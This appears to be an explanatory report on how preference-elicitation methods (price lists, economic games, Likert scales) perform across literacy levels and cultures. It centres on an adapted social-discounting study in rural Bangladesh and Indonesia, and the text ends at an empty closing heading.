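# Eliciting human preferences across literacy levels and cultures

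## What does it mean for a preference measure to work in another population?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want, value or would choose by asking them questions or offering them choices. Economists use it to study saving, risk-taking and generosity. Health agencies use it to learn which treatments patients value most, and companies that build AI chatbots pay people to say which of two replies is better, then train their systems on the answers. Researchers developed most of these methods in rich countries and tested them on people with many years of schooling, very often their own students. They now use the methods almost everywhere, but the same answer may not mean the same thing from a farmer who left school at age eight as from an undergraduate in Arizona.

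An elicitation protocol is the procedure researchers use to measure preferences: the questions, response format, materials, setting, payment and scoring. Translators work on the wording, but the other parts can matter as much. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* (Wen, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of pattern reasoning in rural Zambia. Children recognised fewer patterns than Western norms would predict when the patterns were flat pictures, but did better when researchers laid them out in beans and stones. The test measured ability rather than preference, but materials can also affect the results of preference studies, many of which rely on printed pages, scales and diagrams.

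### The main formats

The simplest format is the self-rating, in which people place themselves on a scale in response to a question such as "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?" Answering takes seconds and requires turning a feeling into a number.

In a hypothetical choice, respondents pick between two options but receive neither: "Imagine that you could have 100 dollars today or 150 dollars in a month. Which would you take?" The choice is incentivised if the researcher may actually pay them what they pick. Respondents in incentivised studies usually make many choices, and the researcher then draws one at random and carries it out. Since any choice could be drawn, respondents have a reason to treat each as real.

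A price list is a series of choices in which one amount changes step by step. *Generalizability is not optional* (Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) presents the following version as typical of research on generosity. A student chooses between 85 dollars for herself and 75 dollars for a particular acquaintance, then between 75 for herself and 75 for the acquaintance, then between 65 and 75, and so on until the amount for herself reaches 5. If she keeps the money at 85 and 75 but gives it away from 65 downwards, her crossover point is 70 dollars, which researchers interpret as the most she would forgo so that the acquaintance gets 75. This scoring works only if she switches once. Someone who switches back and forth has no single crossover point and is called an inconsistent respondent. Researchers often drop such people from the analysis. If one population has far more of them than another,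 dropping them changes who is being compared.

In a paired comparison, the respondent doesn't have to state an amount. The researcher shows two photographs of houses, asks which would be better to live in, and builds a ranking from many such judgements. The chatbot companies' question about two replies is also a paired comparison. A trade-off question is harder because the respondent has to weigh two different goods against each other: "A charity can prevent the death of one child or double the income of some number of poor families for a year. How many families would make the two equally good?"

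### Reliability, construct validity and generalisability

Reliability is the tendency of a measure to give the same result when researchers question the same people again or another laboratory repeats the study with new ones. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. A risk scale could be perfectly reliable but lack construct validity if people's answers reflected a stable habit of picking middle numbers and had little to do with risk. Generalisability is the extent to which a protocol, or a result obtained with it, holds in populations other than the one in which researchers developed the protocol.

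A measure with good construct validity in one population can have poor validity in another. Wen and her co-authors discuss the hook task, which tests children's ability to invent tools by having them bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to get a reward that is out of reach. About half of Western children can do this by the age of seven or eight. In the Congo, 2% of BaYaka children and 14% of Bandongo children aged 4 to 12 solved it. The BaYaka are foragers, and the Bandongo fish and farm. The researchers also watched what the children did with pipe cleaners outside the experiment, and saw them make jewellery, decorations and toys. Wen and colleagues conclude that the task was a poor measure of innovation for these children. Making a bracelet is different from solving a retrieval problem while a stranger watches, so the observations do not establish that the children would have matched Western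 children on a fairer test. But they do make the low scores very weak evidence of a lack of inventiveness.

When a measure gives reliable results but doesn't generalise, the problem is harder to notice because a long run of successful replications looks like strength. Social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people who are more socially distant, had appeared in more than 50 published studies over about ten years when Tiokhin and colleagues reviewed who the participants were. They found 43 groups in 21 publications that had used a comparable protocol. Forty of those groups were American, university students, or both; the exceptions were one sample of Indian online workers and two groups from a study in Singapore. These replications gave good grounds for expecting the effect in another group of students, but almost none for expecting it in a village. When the team ran an adapted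 protocol in rural Bangladesh and Indonesia, the effect did not appear.

The Ultimatum Game has a similar history, but across more populations. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. But in industrialised countries, where most participants have been students, proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the money, and responders often refuse offers below about 30%. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) recount in *The weirdest people in the world?* that by the mid-1990s researchers were taking such results as evidence of evolved motives common to all humans. Two large projects then took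 this game and related ones to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In some of the smallest societies, proposers made low offers and responders did not reject them.

By then the student result had shaped theory. Nowak, Page and Sigmund had simulated how play in the Ultimatum Game evolves, but their model did not reproduce what undergraduates do. They added information about players' reputations, got the fair offers they were looking for, and drew conclusions about how the human sense of fairness evolved. Without reputation, their model's results were much like the behaviour in those smallest societies. If the modellers had been Tsimane, forager-farmers of the Bolivian Amazon, and had data only from Tsimane villages, they would have seen no need to add reputation, and their theory too would have been fitted to one unusual population.

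Henrich and his colleagues gave the general problem its name when they criticised the behavioural sciences for relying on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cite a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. More contentiously, they claim that people from WEIRD societies are often outliers, which would make narrow samples more harmful than if these people were near the middle of the human range. Their evidence comes from vision, fairness, spatial reasoning and several other fields, but it is uneven. Some of it covers a dozen or more societies, while some compares only two groups and so cannot show which one is unusual. They still expect humans to have many psychological similarities,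 but doubt that anyone can identify them from studies of students. Tiokhin's team thought the critique had little practical effect, because authors mostly added a short caveat, cited the paper and carried on as before.

### What differs between two populations

The acronym combines five traits, but American students and villagers in a poor country differ in more ways than that. Literacy is the ability to read and write. Numeracy is the ability to work with numbers, and a market trader who cannot read may be very good at it. Years of schooling measure time in a classroom, not what the pupil learned there. Familiarity with tests means being used to answering a stranger's invented questions one at a time, treating each as separate from the others. Income changes how much a given sum is worth to the person choosing. Language limits the words a translator can use, and culture includes, among much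 else, shared expectations about what is polite, fair or shameful. The remedy depends on which of these affects the answers. Reading the questions aloud helps someone who cannot read, but it does not help someone who finds it odd to choose between two sums that nobody is going to pay.

UNESCO's latest figure, which appears in UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, is 739 million adults and young people without basic literacy skills in 2024. Two-thirds of them are women, and the highest concentrations are in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's notice for *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* (2026) gives the same number. UNESCO's statistics count people aged 15 or over as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults*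 (2026) notes that this does not show whether they can fill out a job application or read health instructions. Presumably well over 739 million adults would struggle with a page of written choices. The literacy rate is no guide to numeracy either, because UNESCO's definition, as quoted in the 2025 edition of *Literacy rates among adults*, generally includes simple arithmetic.

These traits usually vary together, so a gap between two groups' answers cannot be attributed to any one of them. Villagers who differ from Arizona students in literacy, for example, also differ in income, language, customs and experience of questionnaires. Researchers can hold schooling roughly constant by testing students in many countries, but if every laboratory recruits undergraduates, an effect that depends on schooling or city life will appear everywhere and look universal. Tiokhin's team raise this concern about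 the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories in more than 50 countries. The reverse design compares people within one country or city who differ in schooling or wealth. This keeps language and much of culture fixed, though schooling and wealth remain hard to separate. Comparing many societies helps more. Henrich and his co-authors report that, in the economic games, a society's involvement in markets and its participation in a world religion each independently predicted higher offers, which a comparison of two societies could not have shown.

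### Five explanations for a difference

Protocols that fail in a new population seldom fail visibly. In ASU News' *Social scientists’ methods don’t always translate well between cultures* (2018), Daniel Hruschka, an anthropologist who worked on the Bangladesh study, offered the comparison of a kitchen thermometer that explodes when dipped in lava, so everyone knows the measurement has failed. A respondent who misreads a question, however, still gives an answer, and it goes into the data like any other.

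In a hypothetical study, a team asks students in a university town and farmers in a remote district whether they would rather have 100 units of currency today or 150 in a month. Both sums mean about the same to the students as to the farmers. Thirty per cent of the students and 45 per cent of the farmers take the money today. The simplest interpretation is that the farmers are less patient.

But some farmers may have thought they would get the 150 next month in any case and were only being asked if they also wanted 100 now. They would then lose nothing by saying yes, so that answer would not show whether they were patient.

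Alternatively, a key word may have meant something else. Suppose the translator rendered "have" with a verb that people in this district also use for borrowing. A farmer who hears an offer of a loan may sensibly choose the smaller debt, but he is answering a different question from the one the students heard.

The farmers' answers may also have been noisier. People who are tired, bored or new to the exercise sometimes pick at random, and random picks between two options split about evenly, which moves any percentage towards 50. If 30% of the farmers truly preferred the money today and a fraction *g* of them answered at random, the team would observe 30 + 20*g* per cent. For the team to observe 45%, three-quarters of the farmers would have to be guessing, which is a lot, though not impossible. Random guessing alone could not explain an observed figure of 60%, because it cannot turn a minority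 into a majority.

Rules of conduct could also affect the answers. In the farming district it may be rude to refuse money a guest offers, or greedy to hold out for more. Wen and colleagues report a case from Kenya involving a standard test of self-recognition. An experimenter secretly marks a child's face and shows the child a mirror, and a child who wipes off the mark passes. Most of the Kenyan children froze, which the test's usual scoring would have counted as a failure to recognise themselves. Local adults explained that the children knew the experimenter had put the mark there and did not want to disobey an authority by removing it.

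Finally, the farmers may really care more than the students about having money soon. Even then, the label may describe their current circumstances rather than a lasting preference. A farmer whose grain store is empty until the harvest may take the 100 today but choose to wait for the 150 if asked again in a good month.

All five explanations fit the same two percentages, and several can be true at once. The comparison supports the headline only if the protocol has measurement invariance, meaning that the same answer reflects the same underlying attitude in both groups.

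Some responses are hard to classify as either misunderstanding or preference. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, accepted the WEIRD critique's complaint about samples but doubted that the Ultimatum Game had revealed deep differences in psychology. Players receive money they didn't earn and divide it with someone they know nothing about, neither of which happens in ordinary life. They therefore have to guess whether the money is a gift or a wage, and whether the other player has any right to it. The Lamalera, who hunt collectively, made very generous offers and may have regarded the money as joint property. The Tsimane, who farm alone, made very low offers and may have regarded it as their own. Both groups could have the same sense of fairness but apply it to different interpretations of the game.

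This is a conjecture, and Baumard and Sperber propose testing it by telling both groups the same detailed story about where the money came from and how the players are related, then seeing whether they give rights, past contributions and social ties the same weight. A comprehension check would not settle the matter. Henrich and his co-authors note that in almost half of the societies in the later of the two projects, people became more willing to reject offers as these grew too generous, and that substantial efforts to attribute this to confusion have found no support. But a player who thinks of the money as his own can repeat every rule of the game correctly and still be answering a different question from the one the experimenter had in mind. If the aim is to predict how villagers would divide a windfall, his view of who owns it is part of what the researcher wants to know. It becomes a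 problem when the researcher compares his offer with a student's and concludes that one of them cares more about fairness.

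## What do standard protocols assume that respondents can do?

Researchers usually measure social discounting with pencil and paper, using a task that Jones and Rachlin developed with American undergraduates. The respondent imagines a list of the 100 people closest to her, with the closest at number 1. She then considers the people at certain positions, often 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For each person, she works through the price list, choosing between an amount for herself, which falls from 85 dollars to 5, and a fixed 75 dollars for the other person. She makes nine choices per person, or 63 for all seven.

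Suppose the person at number 2 is her sister, and her crossover point is 70 dollars, the same as the student's in the earlier example. For number 20, a former flatmate, she might switch between 45 and 35, a crossover of 40, and for number 100 between 15 and 5, a crossover of 10. These points are 93%, 53% and 13% of the 75 dollars on offer, and the decline is her social discounting. In published studies, such points tend to lie on a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply over the closest people and then flattens out. She would be an inconsistent respondent if, in the choices about her sister, she kept the money at 85, gave it away at 75, kept it at 65 and gave it away from 55 downwards, with crossovers at 80, 70 and 60.

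Undergraduates do this task so easily that its demands are easy to overlook. The respondent must read two options labelled A and B, rank people according to her feelings about them, and treat "number 50" as a particular person. She must also accept that a stranger can ask about giving money to her friends without meaning anything by it, and make each choice without considering the other 62.

### The task in rural Bangladesh

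In *Learning from failures of protocol in cross-cultural research*, Hruschka, Munira and colleagues (2018) describe trying to use this task in rural Bangladesh. Over several rounds of piloting and revision, they found that its designers had assumed respondents were comfortable with numbers, letters, abstract number lines and two-dimensional shapes, and were used to treating each decision as an isolated event. Developing their new tools took four field seasons, according to ASU News. The 200 villagers who eventually took part differed from undergraduates in more than schooling. Their average age was 38, against 19.5 for the American students in the same project, according to Tiokhin's *Improving the Reliability and Generalizability of Scientific Research* (2018), and 83% of the villagers were women.

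The imaginary list of 100 people confused participants, so the team looked for ways to show closeness without numbers. Overlapping circles, overlapping stick figures, and baskets in a row from left to right all failed. The team succeeded when they set out the baskets in a line leading away from the participant, who used them to sort photographs of adults from her village by how close she was to each.

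The two rows of baskets hold the same information, but only the row leading away from the respondent made sense. This is probably because the basket for close friends is physically closer in that row, while reading "closer" and "further" into a left-to-right row takes the kind of practice pupils get from rulers and graphs.

Research with the Yupno of Papua New Guinea supports this explanation. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* asked adults to place numbers on a line from 1 to 10. Unschooled Yupno have precise concepts of number, but they had serious difficulty with the idea that one end of the line stood for 1 and the other for 10. Showing them where 5 belonged did not help, and those who did grasp the ends tended to put the numbers in between at one end or the other. Someone can therefore understand numbers and still fail with a number line. Schooled Yupno did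 not have the same trouble with the ends. The two groups may differ in other ways too, such as age or contact with outsiders, but they share a language and much of their culture.

The Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale, a common measure of closeness, uses pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. The respondent picks the pair that best depicts her relationship with someone. Tiokhin and colleagues used the scale in the United States and rural Indonesia, but participants in Bangladesh had difficulty understanding it, so the team had them place photographs in bins at different distances from themselves instead. Both rural groups were semi-literate, so the researchers could not have predicted from a label like "low-literacy population" which group could use the circles.

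People elsewhere have struggled with drawings of simple shapes, including some with a good deal of schooling. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reviews several cases. McFie found that Ugandan student nurses and technical students approached verbal tests much as English students did, but struggled to build patterns from blocks or reproduce abstract designs from memory. In Jahoda's study, Ghanaian teenagers came close to an English sample on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a visual pattern, but only after considerable familiarisation. Waodani adults in Ecuador had trouble reproducing geometric figures even when they could use string instead of drawing, so unfamiliarity with pencils cannot be the whole reason. These tasks are much harder than judging how far two circles overlap, but the results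 are still a reason to doubt that a diagram is easier than words for someone who cannot read.

Unfamiliar materials can also make schooling look more important than it is. Piazza and colleagues used a computer display to test how well 38 Mundurukú adults in the Brazilian Amazon could estimate quantities, and found a strong correlation with education. *The Use of a Computer Display Exaggerates the Connection Between Education* attributes part of that correlation to the display. People may do worse on a device they are not used to, and those with little schooling are likely to be the least used to it. In a study of preferences, villagers with more schooling might give more orderly answers on a tablet only because they had more practice with screens, and researchers might wrongly conclude that their preferences were clearer.

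### Rebuilding the task

Tiokhin and colleagues list ten changes they made to the standard task. Two are routine in cross-cultural research: they translated the materials, and they piloted the task and added comprehension checks.

The third change was to find the right local word for "close". The researchers listened to how people described good relationships, in which partners care about and help each other. In Bangladesh they settled on *ghonishto*, which literally means thick or viscous. In interviews, villagers described a *ghonishto* friend as someone who helps them and whom they can rely on and discuss sensitive matters with. In Indonesia, translators and local assistants chose *dekat*, which means close.

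The researchers also made three more changes to the list of people. They cut it from 100 people to 20, asked participants to name each person, and had them put the people in order of closeness using cards. In Bangladesh, participants chose from photographs of everyone in the village, while in Indonesia they wrote names on notecards. The experimenter then picked out the people at positions 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, so participants never had to work out in their heads who their tenth-closest acquaintance was.

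These changes have drawbacks. Photographing everyone is possible in a village but hardly in a city, and notecards are only useful to people who can write or have someone to write for them. The shorter list also covers a narrower range of relationships, because it leaves out the acquaintances at positions 50 and 100 and members of the participant's household, who would often be the closest. To include more distant relationships, the researchers added choices about an unknown person and, in Bangladesh, an acquaintance in the village.

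In Bangladesh the team also changed the stakes from money to rice, because they worried that handing out money could harm ongoing relationships with people in the community. The amounts appeared on the slips as pictures. In each country the generous option was worth between half a day's and a full day's wage: 25 dollars for the American students, 50,000 rupiah in Indonesia, and the equivalent of 150 taka in Bangladesh. Participants made six choices for each recipient. The generous amount stayed the same, while the amount for the participant ranged from that full amount down to a tenth of it. At the low end, a Bangladeshi villager chose between half a kilogram of rice for herself and five kilograms for the other person.

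For each choice, the experimenter offered the participant two paper tickets, one for each option. She put the ticket she preferred into a bucket labelled "lottery" and the other into a bucket labelled "trash". At the end, the experimenter drew a ticket from the lottery bucket. If the payment was for the participant, she received it on the spot; if it was for someone else, the team delivered it later without saying who had given it. An undergraduate may need only a sentence explaining that one choice will count, whereas this participant could see which tickets might be drawn and that the rejected ones could not be.

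The last change was to have participants choose behind a screen, so that the experimenter could not see their choices. This made it easier to keep the rice without embarrassment. But the experimenter also would not have noticed if someone mixed up the two buckets, so the comprehension check beforehand mattered a good deal.

The American students in the study also used cards, tickets and buckets, and they still gave less to people further down their lists. The redesigned task can therefore detect social discounting in a population where researchers already expected it. Tiokhin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how each change affected the answers, because they introduced the changes together.

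### Decisions that respondents do not treat as separate

None of these materials ensured that people would treat each decision separately. Paying out one randomly drawn choice is supposed to make respondents do so, but a villager who makes six choices about the same neighbour may well think about them together. If she has already given the neighbour two tickets, she may decide to take the next one for herself. Because the team presented the six choices in random order, taking turns in this way would scatter her gifts over high and low amounts. She would then have several crossover points even if she had understood every ticket.

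Among participants who gave anything, 80% of Bangladeshis and 100% of Indonesians answered inconsistently, switching more than once for at least one recipient. Tiokhin and colleagues consider whether these participants saw their choices as contributions that add up. They also suspect that the lottery may encourage inconsistent answers, which seems plausible because a bucket filling with tickets looks like a running total. If so, the bucket made it harder for participants to treat the choices separately, even though it made random payment easier to understand.

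The usual practice of dropping inconsistent respondents would have removed almost the entire sample in Indonesia, where 42 of the 44 participants gave something. In Bangladesh, 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anyone. Their choices were perfectly consistent, so they would have stayed in the sample while most of the givers were dropped, and the villagers would have appeared even less generous than they were.

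The team therefore scored each participant with a weighted average of her six decisions about a recipient, which they called expected sharing. This score rises with a participant's crossover point if she has only one, and is still usable if she has several. But a person who was taking turns and a person who was guessing could get the same score, so it doesn't show what their answers mean. Inconsistent participants did not otherwise behave differently from consistent ones, which Tiokhin and colleagues take as a sign that the inconsistent participants had understood the task. The villages provide little evidence for this, because only about 40 Bangladeshis gave anything and Indonesia had no consistent givers to compare with.

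### Agree-disagree scales

Economic tasks with tickets and payments are rare outside research, but surveys of health, work and politics use agree-disagree scales almost everywhere. On a Likert scale, the respondent hears or reads a statement and picks one of several graded answers, such as "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", which the researcher scores from 1 to 4. She has to take a position on a statement someone else wrote, decide how strongly she holds that position, and match that strength to a point on the scale.

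*Measuring feasibility* reports that scientists at BRAC, a large development organisation founded in Bangladesh, questioned the use of rating scales there. Earlier research gave some support to their doubts. Flaskerud found that Southeast Asian and Salvadoran respondents preferred to answer yes or no to each item. Agans and colleagues found that Mexican women liked having two options and the chance to describe their experiences at length, and McQuiston and colleagues observed Mexican immigrants who were confused about how one point on the scale differed from the next. Lack of schooling probably does not explain all such differences. Japanese and Chinese immigrants to the United States, for example, chose neutral ratings more often than Americans and positive ratings less often, which could reflect habits of expression among people who understood the scale.

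*Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* shows most clearly what people do when they cannot use a scale. In this field experiment in rural Sierra Leone, about half the survey questions used a Likert scale. The researchers had tested two visual versions and chosen one shaped like stairs, which improved answers in the pretest, but most participants still found the questions difficult in the actual survey. Some used the scale for a few questions and then just said "yes" or "no". Others pointed only to the two ends, alternated between four and five, or pointed to apparently random steps while giving spoken explanations that contradicted their choices. Statements containing a negation caused the most confusion. The researchers mention illiteracy and unfamiliarity with scales as possible causes, along with a tendency to give extreme answers that others have observed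 in collectively oriented groups.

Answering only at the ends of a scale resembles the way some unschooled Yupno placed numbers on a line, and it can create a false difference between populations. Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of people mildly agree with a statement and 30% mildly disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group answers 4 and 2, for an average of 3.4. The second group treats the scale as a yes-or-no question and answers 5 and 1, for an average of 3.8. The second group appears more in favour and appears to have much stronger opinions, although both groups hold the same views.

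A worse problem arises when respondents choose the opposite of the answer they mean. In rural Nepal, researchers testing a measure of women's empowerment found that respondents often explained their reasoning clearly and then picked the wrong response option. *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment* describes a woman who strongly disagreed with the statement that she does not work outside the home because she would get into trouble if she did. She explained that her parents would scold her if she worked outside the home, which confirms the statement. An analyst who had only her answer would conclude that she faced no such constraint, and might count her as more empowered than a woman in the same position who had agreed.

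The wording may have contributed. The questionnaire used the Nepali words *sahamat* and *asahamat* for "agree" and "disagree", but local expressions varied from village to village. Some respondents knew none of the expressions for agreeing and recognised only words such as "true" and "false". According to *Lessons learned in Liberia*, researchers studying trust and teamwork among maternal healthcare workers there replaced "yes" and "no" with "truth" and "lies" so that participants could understand the questions. They also found even short Likert scales unworkable in rural areas. Perhaps judging whether a statement is true is more familiar than agreeing with it. Better word choices might have solved part of the problem in both places, though the Nepali respondents also had the difficulty of distinguishing full from partial agreement.

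Pictures do not reliably help either. *Yes, no, maybe so* describes cognitive interviews in northern India, in which respondents answered questions about how staff had treated women during maternity care and explained how they understood the questions and why they answered as they did. None of the 12 people who received the original questions could make sense of the Likert options. The team tried colours from red to green, numbers in Hindi and English, smiley faces, and "happy" and "unhappy" in place of "agree" and "disagree", but eventually removed the scales. One woman heard the statement that staff had done everything they could to control her pain, and pointed to the saddest face. When asked why, she said the staff had been supportive and had spoken nicely to her, but she had chosen that face because her own had looked like that when she was in pain.

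*Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the Herth Hope Index in Kinyarwanda* reports a more successful attempt, from Rwanda. Translators adapting a questionnaire about hope expected the four agree-disagree options to be hard for people with little education, so they replaced them with pictures of cups holding different amounts of water. Researchers had already used water glasses in Nepal and Afghanistan. Participants interpreted the cups much as the original options were intended. A fuller cup can only mean more of something, whereas a sad face can also depict the person answering. However, the questionnaire was meant for healthcare providers as well as patients, so the result is weaker evidence about people with no schooling at all. The team read the questions aloud because some participants had limited literacy, but participants were confused when an interviewer said "I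 have a positive outlook towards life", perhaps because in speech "I" normally refers to the person talking.

Despite these cases, people with little schooling can give graded answers to some questions. In the social-discounting study, Bangladeshi villagers said whether each recipient was needier than they were, equally needy or less needy, and their answers predicted how much they gave. That question also had three ordered options, but villagers were comparing two real people on something they knew about, not rating the strength of an opinion.

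When a scale causes trouble, interviewers often improvise. *Challenges with interviewer administration of EQ-5D questionnaires in a large-scale population survey* reports what interviewers in China said about a standard health questionnaire, which covers matters such as mobility, self-care and pain. The respondents who had difficulty were typically 60 or older, lived in rural areas and had low literacy. Interviewers spoke to them conversationally and made up examples, such as climbing stairs or walking to the local health centre. One interviewer reported sometimes changing the order of the questions, asking about mobility and pain together if someone had sprained an ankle. These changes probably helped many people answer, but they also meant that the questions varied by interviewer and that the people with the least schooling heard the versions furthest from the standard one.

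Another interviewer thought it more logical to ask first whether the person had a problem and then how bad it was. This two-step format starts with the kind of yes-or-no question that Flaskerud's respondents preferred and still obtains a graded answer. A survey team could write both questions into the questionnaire so that every interviewer used the same words, but it would need to check whether people give the same ratings when asked in two steps as in one.

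## Does generosity fall with social distance in every population?

Jones and Rachlin gave social discounting the formula that researchers still fit to people's answers. They reported in *Social Discounting* (2006) that the amount people would forgo so that someone else got 75 dollars fell along a hyperbola as that person became more distant:

*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

*N* is the recipient's position on the respondent's list of the people closest to her, and *v* is her crossover point for that recipient. *V* is the curve's starting height, the amount she would in theory forgo for someone at no distance from her. *k* is the discount rate, and the larger it is, the faster her generosity falls. At position 1/*k*, *v* is half of *V*.

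Stegall, Collette and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, gave the task to 40 students in Texas, using imaginary money. When they fitted the hyperbola to the students' median answers, *V* was 67.19 dollars and *k* was 0.055. For the person at position 1, *v* is then 67.19/(1 + 0.055 × 1), or about 64 dollars. The same formula gives 32 dollars at position 20 and about 10 dollars at position 100. The curve drops by about 32 dollars between positions 1 and 20, but by less than 8 dollars between positions 50 and 100.

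An exponential curve, in which each step of social distance reduces giving by the same percentage, fits less well. It predicts more giving to the closest people, and less to the most distant, than respondents choose. Delayed rewards lose value along a similar hyperbola, and some researchers have suspected that the two patterns have a common source. But no single curve suits everyone. When Stegall and her co-authors compared four curves for each of 40 students, the plain hyperbola fit best for only 9, the exponential for 7, and a curve with an extra parameter for the other 24.

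Despite this variety, some researchers treated the average pattern as a fact about people in general. Goeree and colleagues titled a paper "The 1/d law of giving", and Vekaria and colleagues described social discounting as robust across settings and cultures. The samples behind such claims, which Tiokhin and colleagues reviewed, were nearly all American or made up of students. Even the studies cited as cross-cultural evidence mostly used students. *What Makes You Generous?* (Ma, Pei and Jin, 2015) compared Chinese participants who had grown up in the countryside with others who had grown up in cities, and found the rural group more generous. That comes closer to a test outside the usual population, but someone who grew up in a village and went on to university is still very different from a villager with little schooling.

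### The results from Bangladesh and Indonesia

Tiokhin and his co-authors ran their adapted task, which used cards and lottery tickets, at three sites. They recruited 40 American undergraduates by email and, in north-western Bangladesh, one person from each of 200 households in four villages. They had expected some social discounting in Bangladesh but found none, so they took an opportunity to repeat the study with 44 people in one rural settlement in West Sumatra, Indonesia.

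The researchers scored the choices with expected sharing, a weighted average that does not require a single crossover point. In Bangladesh, the amounts a villager could forgo for a recipient were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 kilograms of rice, a total of 15.5. Her score is the sum of the amounts she gave up divided by 15.5, so it is 0 if she always kept the rice and 1 if she always gave it away. A villager who kept the rice at 5 and 4 kilograms but gave it away at 3 kilograms and below scores (3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5)/15.5, or 0.42. Another who gave it away at 5, 1 and 0.5 kilograms but kept it at 4, 3 and 2 also scores 0.42, although she has no single crossover point.

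The researchers then estimated how this score changed with the natural logarithm of the recipient's position. They used the logarithm because giving usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. They controlled for how closely the recipient was related to the participant and how needy the participant considered the recipient.

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the predicted score at position 20 is the score at position 1 plus three times the slope. For the American students, that gives 0.71 − 3 × 0.10, or 0.41. The predictions below are for an unrelated recipient whom the participant considers needier than herself.

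| | American students | Bangladeshi villagers | Indonesian villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 200 | 44 |
| Slope on log distance | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.12 to −0.08 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| Predicted score at position 1 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Predicted score at position 20 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Change in score if the recipient is less needy instead of needier | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
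| Slope without holding need and kinship constant | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The villagers in the two countries gave very different amounts, but at both sites their giving depended on need and hardly at all on closeness. For the Americans, moving from position 1 to position 20 lowered the score by 0.30, while the difference between needier and less needy recipients was 0.19. For the Indonesians, the same move lowered the score by about 0.03, and the difference by need was 0.31.

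### What happens when need is left out

The Indonesian result changes without need and kinship in the model, as the last row of the table shows. The slope is then −0.04, too large to attribute to chance, and the predicted score falls from 0.55 at position 1 to about 0.43 at position 20. Tiokhin reports in his dissertation that adding kinship alone weakens the slope only to −0.03, so need accounts for most of the change. He and his co-authors conclude that need confounded the result, because participants tended to see the people closest to them as needier and gave them more for that reason.

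The Indonesians' generosity therefore fell with social distance, at a bit over a third of the American rate, but the study did not detect an effect of distance among people in equal need. The standard task doesn't ask about need, so the first result is the right one for comparing these villagers with the students in earlier research. In Bangladesh the slope is 0.00 whether or not need is controlled for.

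The ratings of need may also be biased, because participants gave them after making their choices. Someone who had just given several tickets to her cousin may have been inclined to describe the cousin as needy. If people did this, holding need constant would remove part of a real effect of closeness. Nothing in the results shows that they did, but the researchers could have avoided the doubt by asking about need beforehand, or by asking someone else in the village.

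### Did the lists capture closeness?

A flat slope would mean little if participants had ordered their cards arbitrarily, so Tiokhin and colleagues compared the order with participants' separate ratings of closeness, made with overlapping circles or, in Bangladesh, with bins. At all three sites, participants rated people further down the list as less close and were also less closely related to them.

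This is good evidence that the order was meaningful, but the list may have covered a narrower range of closeness in a village than on a campus. If a villager feels nearly as close to her twentieth acquaintance as to her first, she has little reason to treat them differently. The Indonesian ratings allow a rough test because they used the same circles as the American ones. Rated closeness fell about 70% as steeply down the Indonesian lists as down the American ones. If the villagers' giving had followed closeness as the students' did, their slope would have been around −0.07, well outside the interval for Indonesia. The same calculation isn't possible for Bangladesh, because the bins and the circles there have different units.

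In an earlier study in Bangladesh, Hackman and colleagues found that social distance was strongly related to how much villagers reported helping one another, which supports the measure of closeness. But this finding also limits what the new result can mean, because people in these communities may well help their close friends more in everyday life and still ignore closeness when an outsider offers them rice to give away anonymously. The villagers' reports could be inaccurate, since people may be more likely to remember helping friends than helping others.

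### The villagers who gave nothing

According to the article, 160 of the 200 Bangladeshis gave nothing to anyone, which leaves 40 who gave something, but the researchers had only 35 people when they repeated the analysis with just those who gave. The 35 matches the supplement in Tiokhin's dissertation, where 165 people kept everything in their choices about positions 1 to 20. The other five presumably gave only to an unknown person or a village acquaintance, the two recipients that the main analysis leaves out.

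In the Bangladeshi sample, 165 people gave nothing at any of the five positions, so the average could hardly fall with distance. The analysis of the 35 givers is therefore more informative than the slope for the whole sample. Their slope was 0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.04, which excludes anything close to the American slope. They did respond to need, giving 0.30 less to less needy recipients than to needier ones.

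The other 165 could have had preferences that the task was too coarse to detect. Suppose a villager would give up a quarter of a kilogram of rice for her closest friend and nothing for an acquaintance. The smallest sacrifice on offer was half a kilogram, so she would keep the rice both times and her slope would be zero. Tiokhin and colleagues reply that half a kilogram is already a small sacrifice when the other person gets five, and that the Indonesians gave far more but showed no independent effect of distance. Both points are true, but neither shows what these 165 people would have done with smaller amounts, so the evidence against social discounting effectively comes from 35 Bangladeshis and 42 Indonesians.

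The average may also hide differences between villagers. When Tiokhin compared statistical models for each site, the Bangladeshi data favoured one in which the effect of distance varied from person to person. Some villagers may have given more to close people and others more to distant ones, so that the average effect was zero. However, the same result could arise even if nobody paid attention to closeness, if most people always gave nothing and a few gave varying amounts.

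### Inconsistent choices

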